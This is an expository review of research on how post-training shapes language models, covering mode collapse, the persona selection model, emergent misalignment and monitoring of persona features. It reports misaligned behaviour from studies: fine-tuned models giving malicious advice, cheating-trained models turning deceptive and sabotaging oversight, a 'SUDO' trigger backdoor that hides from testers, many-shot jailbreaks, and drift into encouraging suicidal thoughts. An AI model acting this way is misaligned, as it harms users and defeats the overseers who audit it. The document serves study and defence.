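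Such gains look rare in released models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 of these models with the reasoning models they started from. Under tight length limits, accuracy changed mostly because of whether the model finished its answer within the limit. Otherwise, the trained models were mainly more reliable on problems their starting models could already solve. Problems that only one of the two models could solve in eight attempts shifted accuracy by a net 2.1 percentage points at most. This figure is gains minus losses, so it also shows little sign of serious net loss, but eight attempts are too few to detect the declines that Yue and colleagues found at 256.

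Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. In image-classification experiments where they controlled the pretraining data, training on the rare, hard classes initially widened what the model could do but later made it forget the easy ones. They suggest that language models gain new abilities mainly in domains where the base model is weak and has little to forget, and that forgetting can outweigh the gains in domains it already knows well.

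### When a loss is good for safety

Removing a harmful ability from a model protects people better than making it rare, but failed prompts alone don't prove that the ability is gone, as the recovery of steerability shows. If users can only prompt the model, it may be enough that prompts can't elicit the ability. Testers also need to measure how much training it takes to restore the ability if the model's weights are public or customers can fine-tune it.

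General narrowing also doesn't reliably remove the abilities a developer would want removed. According to Zhou, training loses solutions because they are rare and go unsampled, whether or not they are useful. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability has to target it specifically.

Losing the ability to represent other views also harms safety. An assistant may reasonably suggest recipes with meat by default, but it should stop when a user says she is vegan. If it can't be steered, it serves only people who already share its default. Developers also lose a quick way to correct the model. If a flawed reward has given a deployed model a bad default, they can normally change its standing instructions the same day, but a model that no longer follows instructions against its default needs retraining.

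These aims can conflict, because developers want a model to resist some requests to change its principles and follow others. The DPO results suggest that a model can have a firm default and still be broadly steerable when training is gentle, at least on questions where both answers are acceptable. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether a model can stay that steerable while learning to refuse harmful instructions.

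## The case that post-training selects a persona

A base model can continue a physician's letter, a teenager's forum post or a villain's speech, because its training text includes writers and characters of all these kinds. One explanation of mode collapse is that post-training selects a single persona from this range, which the model then uses to answer users. Its answers then vary less, as one person's answers would vary less than those of many different people.

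*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict their behaviour.

### The base model as a mixture of characters

If $c$ stands for a character, the hypothesis describes the base model as a mixture:

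$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

The first factor, $p(c \mid x)$, is the probability that character $c$ is writing, given the prompt $x$. The second is the probability that $c$ would write response $y$. A prompt that opens like a legal brief gives more weight to lawyers, and one that opens with "lol" gives more weight to teenagers. According to the hypothesis, post-training mainly changes these weights and largely leaves alone what each character would write.

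The entropy of the response splits in the same way:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + H(Y \mid x, C)$$

The last term is the variety that remains once the character is known. The term before it, the mutual information, is the variety that comes from not knowing which character is speaking. Suppose ten characters are equally likely, each gives one of two equally likely answers, and no two characters share an answer. The model then has 20 equally likely answers, for an entropy of 3.0 nats. After training selects one character, only two answers remain and the entropy falls to 0.69 nats, although that character behaves exactly as before.

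Training examples act as evidence about the character. After $n$ examples, each a prompt $x_i$ with a response $y_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid \text{examples}) \propto p(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Because the probabilities multiply, a slight but steady preference for one character's responses is enough to rule out the others.

### From simulators to the persona selection model

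In 2022, janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which govern a world containing people with goals but have no goals of their own. In the same way, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are what it simulates. In a January 2023 post about janus's *Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander applied this idea to assistants. He wrote that if developers punish a simulator for playing bad characters, it ends up playing only one, the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Lambert quotes Alexander's post in a course on RLHF.

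Janus's post on mode collapse suggested that text-davinci-002 behaved more like an agent pursuing a goal than like a simulator. In reply, Tan Zhi-Xuan described a language model as a mixture of conversational agents: the model first draws a goal for the conversation, then chooses words to suit it. In this account, human feedback concentrates the distribution on goals that raters approve of, and few goals remain likely if raters score everything on a single scale of goodness. Tan expected less collapse if raters judged responses on several criteria, such as interest and accuracy.

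Gwern, replying to the same post, distinguished uncertainty about who is speaking from uncertainty about what the speaker is observing. Training removes the first kind but should leave the second, so a model that has settled on one character could still treat a coin toss as random. It should also keep its base-model predictions for text that every character would write alike, such as the output of a Python program. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured much lower entropy on a model's own chat responses than on web text, which fits this idea. The idea fits less well with text-davinci-002, which favoured certain numbers when asked for a random one. As a remedy, Gwern proposed labelling each rating with the person who gave it, so that the model learns many raters' tastes and a user can ask for any one of them.

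Later writing examined the character that survives. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) discussed how developers had invented the assistant. According to a reader's comment on the essay, its main point is that the character began as a very incomplete sketch, and models filled in the rest partly from what people write about language models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the hypothesis its current name in *The Persona Selection Model*. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they do not claim that the idea is original. They point out that a base model already works as a crude assistant when its prompt contains examples of one. An early prompt of this kind consisted of fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. In their view, post-training continues the selection of an assistant persona that such a prompt begins.

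The formal version of *the persona selection model* holds that pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Post-training updates that distribution, and each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the text of a conversation continue to affect which Assistant appears. On this view, one should predict the system's behaviour by asking what the Assistant would do.

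The theory allows post-training to teach new skills. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it in post-training, and it learns the format as something the Assistant knows. The theory also allows the model to stop playing the Assistant. Some assistants, when asked to repeat one word many times, eventually start producing text that resembles their pretraining data. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains.

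This view makes some odd behaviour easier to understand. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model then said the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded that goal, so the model probably took it from stories about machines.

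### Why the Bayesian result is not evidence

Proponents often cite the proof by Korbak and colleagues that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to Bayesian inference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), for example, restates it with the base model as the prior and the reward as the log-likelihood. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards so that the highest is zero leaves the tilted distribution $\pi^*_\beta$ unchanged and puts $e^{\beta r}$ between 0 and 1, so $e^{\beta r}$ can stand for the probability that a judge approves the response. $\pi^*_\beta$ is then a posterior, the base model's distribution given that the judge approved.

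This argument does not involve characters. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents and notes that it is mathematically the same as the standard justification of variational inference, a general method for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

In fact, any reweighting of the base model can be written as conditioning. Take a new distribution $\pi'$ that gives probability only to responses the base model could give. Let $w(y) = \pi'(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, and let $W$ be the largest value of $w$. Now imagine a judge who approves response $y$ with probability $w(y)/W$. The base model's responses pass this judge with total probability $1/W$, and the distribution of those that pass is

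$$\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, w(y)/W}{1/W} = \pi'(y)$$

A model trained to use an odd number of words in every reply is a base model conditioned on replies with an odd word count, but that isn't what people normally mean by a persona.

Applying the reward to the mixture shows what a persona account has to add. At the optimum,

$$p^*(c \mid x) \propto p(c \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big], \qquad p^*(y \mid x, c) \propto p(y \mid x, c)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

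Characters whose answers score well gain weight, but each character's answers also shift towards higher reward. Suppose that before training, a careful and a careless writer are equally likely, and give good answers 80% and 20% of the time. Good answers earn a reward of 1, other answers earn 0, and $\beta = 3$. At the optimum, the careful writer's weight rises from 50% to 77%, while the careless writer now gives good answers 83% of the time. Overall, 95% of answers are good. That figure alone doesn't show how much training selected between the characters and how much it changed their answers.

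If post-training has selected a careful writer persona, the model should also be careful on tasks outside the training data. There would be no particular reason to expect this if training had only improved its answers to certain prompts.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known case of behaviour changing in this way is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples becomes broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming.

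In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment. They generated 6,000 user queries in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned models on these answers, then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. A response counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

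Fine-tuning on every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than absurd ones. The effect was about as large in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so safety training gave little protection against this kind of fine-tuning.

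The persona account explains the result as an inference about what sort of person would write the training examples. Someone who adds security flaws to a customer's code without saying so is more likely to be malicious than an ordinary programmer is. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious writer is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to produce each flawed answer. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes malice about as likely as not. Models learn more slowly than this in real fine-tuning, but over thousands of examples, much weaker updates can add up to the same shift.

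Reinforcement learning also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it gives the model much less detail about a bad character than a written example does. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it. In their reasoning, some of the retrained models described another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", while the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT.

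The misalignment was also easy to reverse, as fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 200 harmless samples suppressed it completely. We would expect such a quick reversal if training had only shifted probability from one character to another. However, experiments by He and colleagues show that a behaviour can disappear from tests and still be easy to retrain.

More realistic data gave weaker results. Models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Wrong answers written by people rather than a language model caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The synthetic answers may suggest a bad character more clearly than ordinary human mistakes do.

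Experiments that involve no wrongdoing arguably support the persona account better, because their results don't depend on a general tendency towards badness. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by giving the number of US states as 38. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. The training data contained no German replies, but the model replied in German when told that it was Pangolin. Both results make sense if the models learned facts about a speaker and acted on them.

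*Inoculation prompting* changes what a training example implies about its author. Developers keep the bad responses but rewrite the prompts so that the user asks for them. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained this way on insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, describes the same remedy for a version of Claude that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and also misbehaved more widely. When researchers explicitly asked for cheating during training, the wider misbehaviour no longer appeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

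In the worked example, a well-meaning writer is as likely as a malicious one to supply flawed code when asked for it. Each example then multiplies the odds by 1 instead of 2, so they stay at 1 to 1,000 however long training lasts. This is good evidence for the account because the responses are the same and only the prompts differ. However, there are rival explanations for both inoculation and emergent misalignment.

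In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried training character directly. They had a model answer questions from three of Wang and colleagues' subject areas as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on the answers. The traits carried over to subjects outside the training data, though the evil trait carried over more weakly than the other two. The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for misalignment than models trained on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice, whose scores were close to zero. The models trained on evil answers also kept their general knowledge, whereas training on the incorrect advice reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

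Su and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment comes from a change of character and not from the spread of wrong information, but their comparison doesn't settle this. The evil answers were openly malicious, so a model could simply imitate the malice, while incorrect advice at most hints at a malicious author. These two smaller models also scored near zero with incorrect advice, so they did not reproduce what Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-4o with such data.

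### Personas inside the network

If post-training selects from existing characters, the base model should already represent those characters, and the same representations should still affect behaviour after post-training. Researchers look for them in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation pattern into a few features from a large set. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million features. They measured which features became more active in the misaligned models and tested 1,000 of these by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making the text incoherent.

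The strongest of these is the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers had selected features for this sort of effect, so the effect alone is weak evidence about personas. Better evidence comes from pretraining documents, where the feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters.

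A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues showing that system prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning all shift a model along the same vectors. This supports the comparison between training and prompting, since both seem to act on the same internal variable.

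*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from checkpoints of a base model. The vectors formed early in pretraining and still steered the model after all of post-training. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly each trait shows, with most of the suppression happening during DPO. The experiment supports the claim about pretraining better than the claim about post-training, because a vector formed in pretraining can keep working even if post-training has also added new mechanisms.

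*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar continuity for emotions. Simple classifiers detected emotional content as accurately from a base model's activations as from its instruction-tuned version's. The paper presents this as support for persona selection, but the result shows only that the representation existed before post-training, not that post-training used it to select a persona.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant persona in models' activations. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and hive mind. Each model answered 240 questions per role under five different system prompts, giving 1,200 responses for each role. A second model checked whether each response stayed in the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over those that did to get a vector for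 each role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most.

The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lay at one end, and analysts, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 spanning all the roles, the models' default persona was 0.03 from the analysts' end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from both ends. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average default activation and the average activation across all the roles. This axis points in much the same direction as the main one.

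Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt a role fully. When told to act as a lawyer, an unsteered model may offer legal help while still calling itself a language model, but a steered one was more likely to claim to be the lawyer. Stronger steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style, whatever the role.

To test whether the axis predates post-training, the researchers fed the role-playing responses to the base version of Gemma. The resulting directions were almost identical to those from the post-trained model. Because the post-trained model had written the responses, this shows that the base model distinguishes the same characters when it reads them, but it doesn't show how often the base model would produce them. Steering base models along the axis promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches and inhibited spiritual ones. The Assistant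 seems to be built partly from these professions, which fits the idea of selection. However, the directions found from the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat responses.

### What proponents conclude for safety

Mode collapse by itself makes behaviour repeatable, but persona selection would also make it easier to predict. If an assistant's behaviour comes from a humanlike character, its failures should be recognisable. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than from drives that no human would understand. An auditor could then list likely failures before seeing any.

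By the same reasoning, when developers choose which responses to train on, they should ask what each response implies about its author as well as whether it is acceptable. For example, an assistant that has to keep its instructions confidential could claim not to know them or say that it can't disclose them. Both answers protect the instructions, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

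Audits could also use representations that the model learned in pretraining. Human writing contains deception, so researchers can find the activations that accompany it in stories and then watch for them in the Assistant. Anthropic already monitors activations for traits such as deception in its audits before release. Wang and colleagues found that the average activity of the toxic persona feature separated misaligned models from aligned ones, and that it sometimes rose before sampled responses showed any misalignment. Monitoring such features could therefore help auditors detect misalignment that is too rare to appear in samples.

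Marks and colleagues caution that this evidence could be skewed, because representations carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones learned afterwards. If so, researchers would find mostly familiar traits even in a model that had also acquired unfamiliar ones, and an audit based on known traits would miss the rest.

If the Assistant draws on characters in the pretraining text, how that text portrays AI also matters. Fiction includes HAL 9000 and the Terminator, but few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or who work alongside thousands of copies of themselves. Marks and colleagues therefore propose adding stories about AI systems that behave well, citing Tice and colleagues' finding that the effects of such text survived post-training. They see Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the character it wants, as partly serving this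 purpose.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a related risk. If post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant inherits whatever values those fragments carry. Some may be ones its developers never intended and wouldn't think to test for.

The selected persona also isn't permanent, because training leaves a distribution over characters and later text can still change how likely each one is. Wolf and colleagues used a two-writer model of this kind to argue that, for any behaviour, some prompt can elicit it. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks the same way. These prompts contain a long series of made-up exchanges in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, and each exchange is further evidence that this assistant complies.

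Ordinary conversations can move the persona too. Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding, practical questions and other well-defined tasks, but often drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed the model to reflect on its own processes. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting its activations to a normal range along the axis reduced the harmful behaviour, and doing so did not reduce models' capabilities in their tests. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to its persona.

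Someone could also exploit this. Su and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 harmful responses to prompts that began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO", and 500 good responses to the same prompts without it. The trained trait then appeared strongly when the trigger was present and stayed near its normal level without it. To a tester who didn't know the trigger, the model would still have seemed to be the ordinary Assistant.

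## Where persona selection does not explain the narrowing

If post-training only selected a persona, the model's answers should still vary as much as that persona's would. A character who likes both tea and coffee should sometimes ask for one and sometimes for the other. But much of the measured narrowing goes beyond what a persona would explain, extending to choices such as picking a random number, where few characters would have a reason to give the same answer every time.

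### Variety within one character

A response's total entropy is the information it carries about the character plus the variety that remains once the character is known. Selecting a persona removes only the first part. The simplest rival explanation is sharpening, in which training raises every probability to some power, as a low temperature does. Sharpening also shrinks the second part.

Suppose a base model gives one character a weight of 60% and another 40%. Each character has two possible answers, which it gives 70% and 30% of the time, and the two characters share no answers. The table compares selecting the first character with raising all four answer probabilities to the tenth power.

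| | Information about the character (nats) | Variety within a character (nats) | Total entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| After selection | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| After sharpening | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

To run this test on a real model, researchers have to fix the character with a prompt and sample many times. They also have to describe the character without referring to its answers. Otherwise a defender of persona selection could always say that training had selected a character who only says 42, and no result could count against the theory.

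Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) made a similar measurement while studying simulated survey respondents in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They gave GPT-4o 100 combinations of a persona and an opinion question, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. For 57% of the combinations, the model gave the same answer every time. The average entropy was 9% of the maximum for five options, or about 1.2 effective options.

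Some repetition is to be expected here, since a real person would often repeat an opinion too. But each persona consisted of only six facts, such as age, income and party, and people who share those facts still disagree with each other. The experiment also had no base model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the repetition came from post-training.

### Random numbers

Requests for random choices give a cleaner test, because the instruction specifies how much the answers should vary. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. When they asked for an integer from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls.

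Some habits of post-trained models look human, which fits the persona account. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, as people do. When asked for ten random numbers from 0 to 10, they most often gave a sequence with no repeats, whereas random sequences usually contain some. In rock-paper-scissors, they were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often are.

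But people vary far more than these models. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, cites surveys in which 28% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. A model that imitated people's choices should say 7 at roughly that rate. The surveys measure differences between people, so each person might still give the same number every time. That would not explain why GPT-4o also failed to follow explicit instructions about frequency. When Jang and colleagues told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in every call, and it switched to B when they swapped the percentages.

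The same model described the 70/30 split correctly when asked for the whole distribution in one response. Across five such tasks, its descriptions put an average of 3% of the probability on the wrong options, whereas repeated sampling misplaced at least 43% under every prompt tested. The model represented the right mixture but didn't reproduce it across separate calls.

Marks and colleagues attribute some mistakes a human wouldn't make to the limited abilities of the underlying model, which may fail to portray a character. That could partly explain the problem here, because base models also sample imperfectly. But Jang and colleagues found that post-training made the problem worse in all three model families they compared. In OLMo 2, the misplaced probability rose from 24% in the base model to 32% after SFT, 41% after DPO and 44% after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining of a Qwen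 model, mainly on code, caused no such increase.

Christiano's explanation of the early reports fits these results better. He suggested that much of fine-tuning teaches a model to stick to the answer it would give at temperature zero, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. He thought the effect would resemble scaling up all the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities, which sharpens the distribution. In the swap experiment, GPT-4o did give the more likely answer each time. Another participant in the discussion preferred Christiano's explanation to Tan's, in which training narrows the model's conversational goals, because it is hard to think of a goal for which 97 is the best random number.

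Taken literally, sharpening can't change which answer is most likely. West and Potts's result fits this, because 7 was already the most likely answer in the base version of the Llama models they tested, though by a much smaller margin. Ansari's results mostly don't fit. He computed the probability of each integer directly from the models' token probabilities instead of sampling, and included the probability that the model stops after writing the integer. For integers from 1 to 30, all 15 post-trained models had less uniform distributions than their base models, but only three kept the same most likely integer.

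The results for Gemma 3 4B depart far from what sharpening would produce. Its base model gave the number 5 a probability of 6% and the number 17 about 3%. Raising those probabilities to the tenth power would favour 5 by roughly 800 to 1, yet the post-trained model chose 17 more than 99.9% of the time.

Ansari showed the base models two worked examples and gave the post-trained models a chat prompt. Many of the base models had only slight preferences, so this difference in prompts could have changed their favourites. This explanation is less convincing where the base model had a strong preference. The Qwen3 1.7B base model chose the number 17 over five times as often as it would have by choosing uniformly, but after post-training it almost never chose 17 and answered 15 in 99% of cases.

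Ansari also found that only the post-trained models avoided round numbers. When choosing from 1 to 100, the median base model gave multiples of 10 about 92% of the probability they would have under a uniform choice, while the median post-trained model gave them almost none. Some of this drop follows from concentration alone, because a model that nearly always gives one number has little probability left for the others. Overall, the evidence suggests that post-training makes models concentrate on one answer, as Christiano thought, but that it often changes which answer they favor.

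The bias also depends on the prompt and the training recipe. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5 chose almost uniformly from the integers between -10 and 10 when asked in English, but collapsed completely when asked in Chinese. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, the follow-up to janus's post, reports that text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Even a very strong preference for one number in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a stable disposition.

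### When the characters themselves deteriorate

Under persona selection, the other characters remain intact while one takes over. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, question whether this holds in emergent misalignment. They propose that the narrow training that causes it also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained matched versions on secure code as controls. Each model answered 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialised in Himalayan flora. They repeated every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1.

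The characters' answers became more extreme. GPT-4o originally chose an endpoint of the six-point scale 19% of the time. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. On average across the four families, the overall distribution of answers shifted by a KL divergence of 2.03 bits after insecure code and 0.57 bits after secure code.

Answers from the same character also became less stable. Costa and Vicente measure robustness as the inverse of the average standard deviation across repetitions. It fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so the typical spread of answers became about 4 and 2.5 times as large. In GPT-4o trained on insecure code, repeated answers differed by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 pairs of character and question, compared with two pairs after training on secure code and none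 in the original model.

Variety within a character therefore increased, whereas sharpening would have reduced it. Selection of a malicious Assistant doesn't easily explain the results either. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, ratings for care and fairness fell, but in the insecure models they stayed high. The familiar villains they tried didn't reproduce the pattern, although training may have selected a character they didn't try.

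They also looked for damage inside Qwen3-235B by recording its activations for 1,000 characters. From these they computed the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one independent direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, and the ratio approaches 1 as a single direction comes to dominate. Shifting every character equally towards malice would not change the ratio. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the change after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point.

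This internal evidence is weak because fine-tuning had harmed Qwen3 in general. Its coherence score on open-ended answers fell from 99 out of 100 to 46 after fine-tuning on secure code and 51 after insecure code. The evidence from GPT-4o is stronger because its coherence stayed at 96 after insecure code, and it answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task with the same response format. But much of the instability also appeared after harmless training, so that part isn't specific to misalignment.

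Ordinary post-training may also reduce the range of characters a model can play. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analysed 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from many authors' perspectives. This resembles the loss of steerability in models trained towards one side of a disagreement.

### A return to the base model

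In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) offers a simpler explanation of the same failures. He argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes earlier alignment training, so behaviours of the base model return. He compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the instruction-tuned version, before and after the latter was fine-tuned on insecure code.

He measured how likely each version was to produce a reply in which the assistant wished it could kill people who were dangerous to it. The base and insecure models gave this reply similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the instruction-tuned model concentrated its probability on words such as "help". The other two spread theirs more widely, including over words such as "control" and "erase".

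Giordani also compared the gradients, the weight changes computed from a training example, when identical insecure code answered either an ordinary request or a request for insecure code for educational purposes. The two sets of gradients often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions. He takes this as a sign that training on the ordinary requests works against alignment. But he subtracted the mean gradient before comparing them, which can make two groups look opposed even when their original directions mostly agree. Persona selection also predicts a difference, since insecure code suggests a malicious author only when the user didn't ask for it.

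The accounts differ more clearly on how often the model should behave badly. A model that has returned to base behaviour should be malicious about as often as the base model given the same prompt. Selecting a malicious persona could make the rate far higher. Giordani reports similar patterns across datasets, but the probability a model assigns to a prewritten harmful reply doesn't show how often it would write harmful replies itself.

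Wang and colleagues found that bad advice affected GPT-4o about equally with and without safety training, which counts against erosion of safety training as the full explanation. If misalignment came only from losing safety training, the version without it should have been misaligned before it was exposed to any bad advice.

| Explanation | Answers from one character | Other characters, when requested |
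|---|---|---|
| Persona selection | As varied as before | Still available |
| Sharpening | Less varied | Available but more repetitive |
| Persona-model collapse | Extreme and unstable | Less distinct |
| Return to the base model | As varied as in the base model | As available as in the base model |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. Costa and Vicente say explicitly that training may both select a darker Assistant and damage the characters. Misaligned training doesn't always narrow a model further, since Giordani found higher entropy and Costa and Vicente found unstable answers. A developer therefore can't rely on low entropy to detect such training.

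### How much the Assistant explains

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. The views differ mainly in whether the network has goals separate from the character's. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at one extreme. It holds that the network pursues its own, possibly inscrutable goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. The "operating system" view, at the other extreme, holds that the network merely runs a simulation and that all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters.

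On the intermediate "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching would mislead the user even though neither character is dishonest.

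Goals could also belong to a character other than the Assistant. An "actor" persona might play the Assistant and sometimes distort the part. The model might also continue a story in which a helpful assistant later becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant never planned it.

Marks and colleagues find the evidence inconclusive. Outside the chat format, post-trained models usually continue text much as base models do. For example, given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and completed the file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view, because no separate goals appear when the Assistant is absent.

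A coin-flip experiment suggests that persona selection does not explain all of the narrowing. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decided between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model fill in the result. In one example, heads led to a probability question and tails to a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 combinations of tasks, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

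The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text the Assistant wasn't supposed to write. This could happen because the network itself has preferences, or because it tends to predict stories that turn out the way the Assistant would prefer. Defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other characters.

Post-training also adds internal features that the base model lacks. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which these made up less than 1% of all features, and many related to refusals, false information or the chat format. These few features could still have a large effect, since a single feature may control an important behaviour. Because of these features and the coin flips, Marks and colleagues reject the strict view that fine-tuning merely conditions the base model's predictions.

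Heavier reinforcement learning could weaken the persona account. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go without human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. In a language model, reusing a character is probably easier than learning such behaviour from scratch. That advantage may shrink if developers train models on tasks unlike what human characters do, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

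### Whether conditioning is safer than RLHF

In 2022, contributors to the forum LessWrong debated whether conditioning a predictive model on good behaviour would be safer than training it with RLHF. Conditioning could mean training a model on text labelled with ratings, then asking it to predict highly rated text. Supporters thought that such a model would remain a predictor and that its outputs would still be meaningful as probabilities, because prediction training rewards accurate probabilities, while RLHF rewards whatever scores well.

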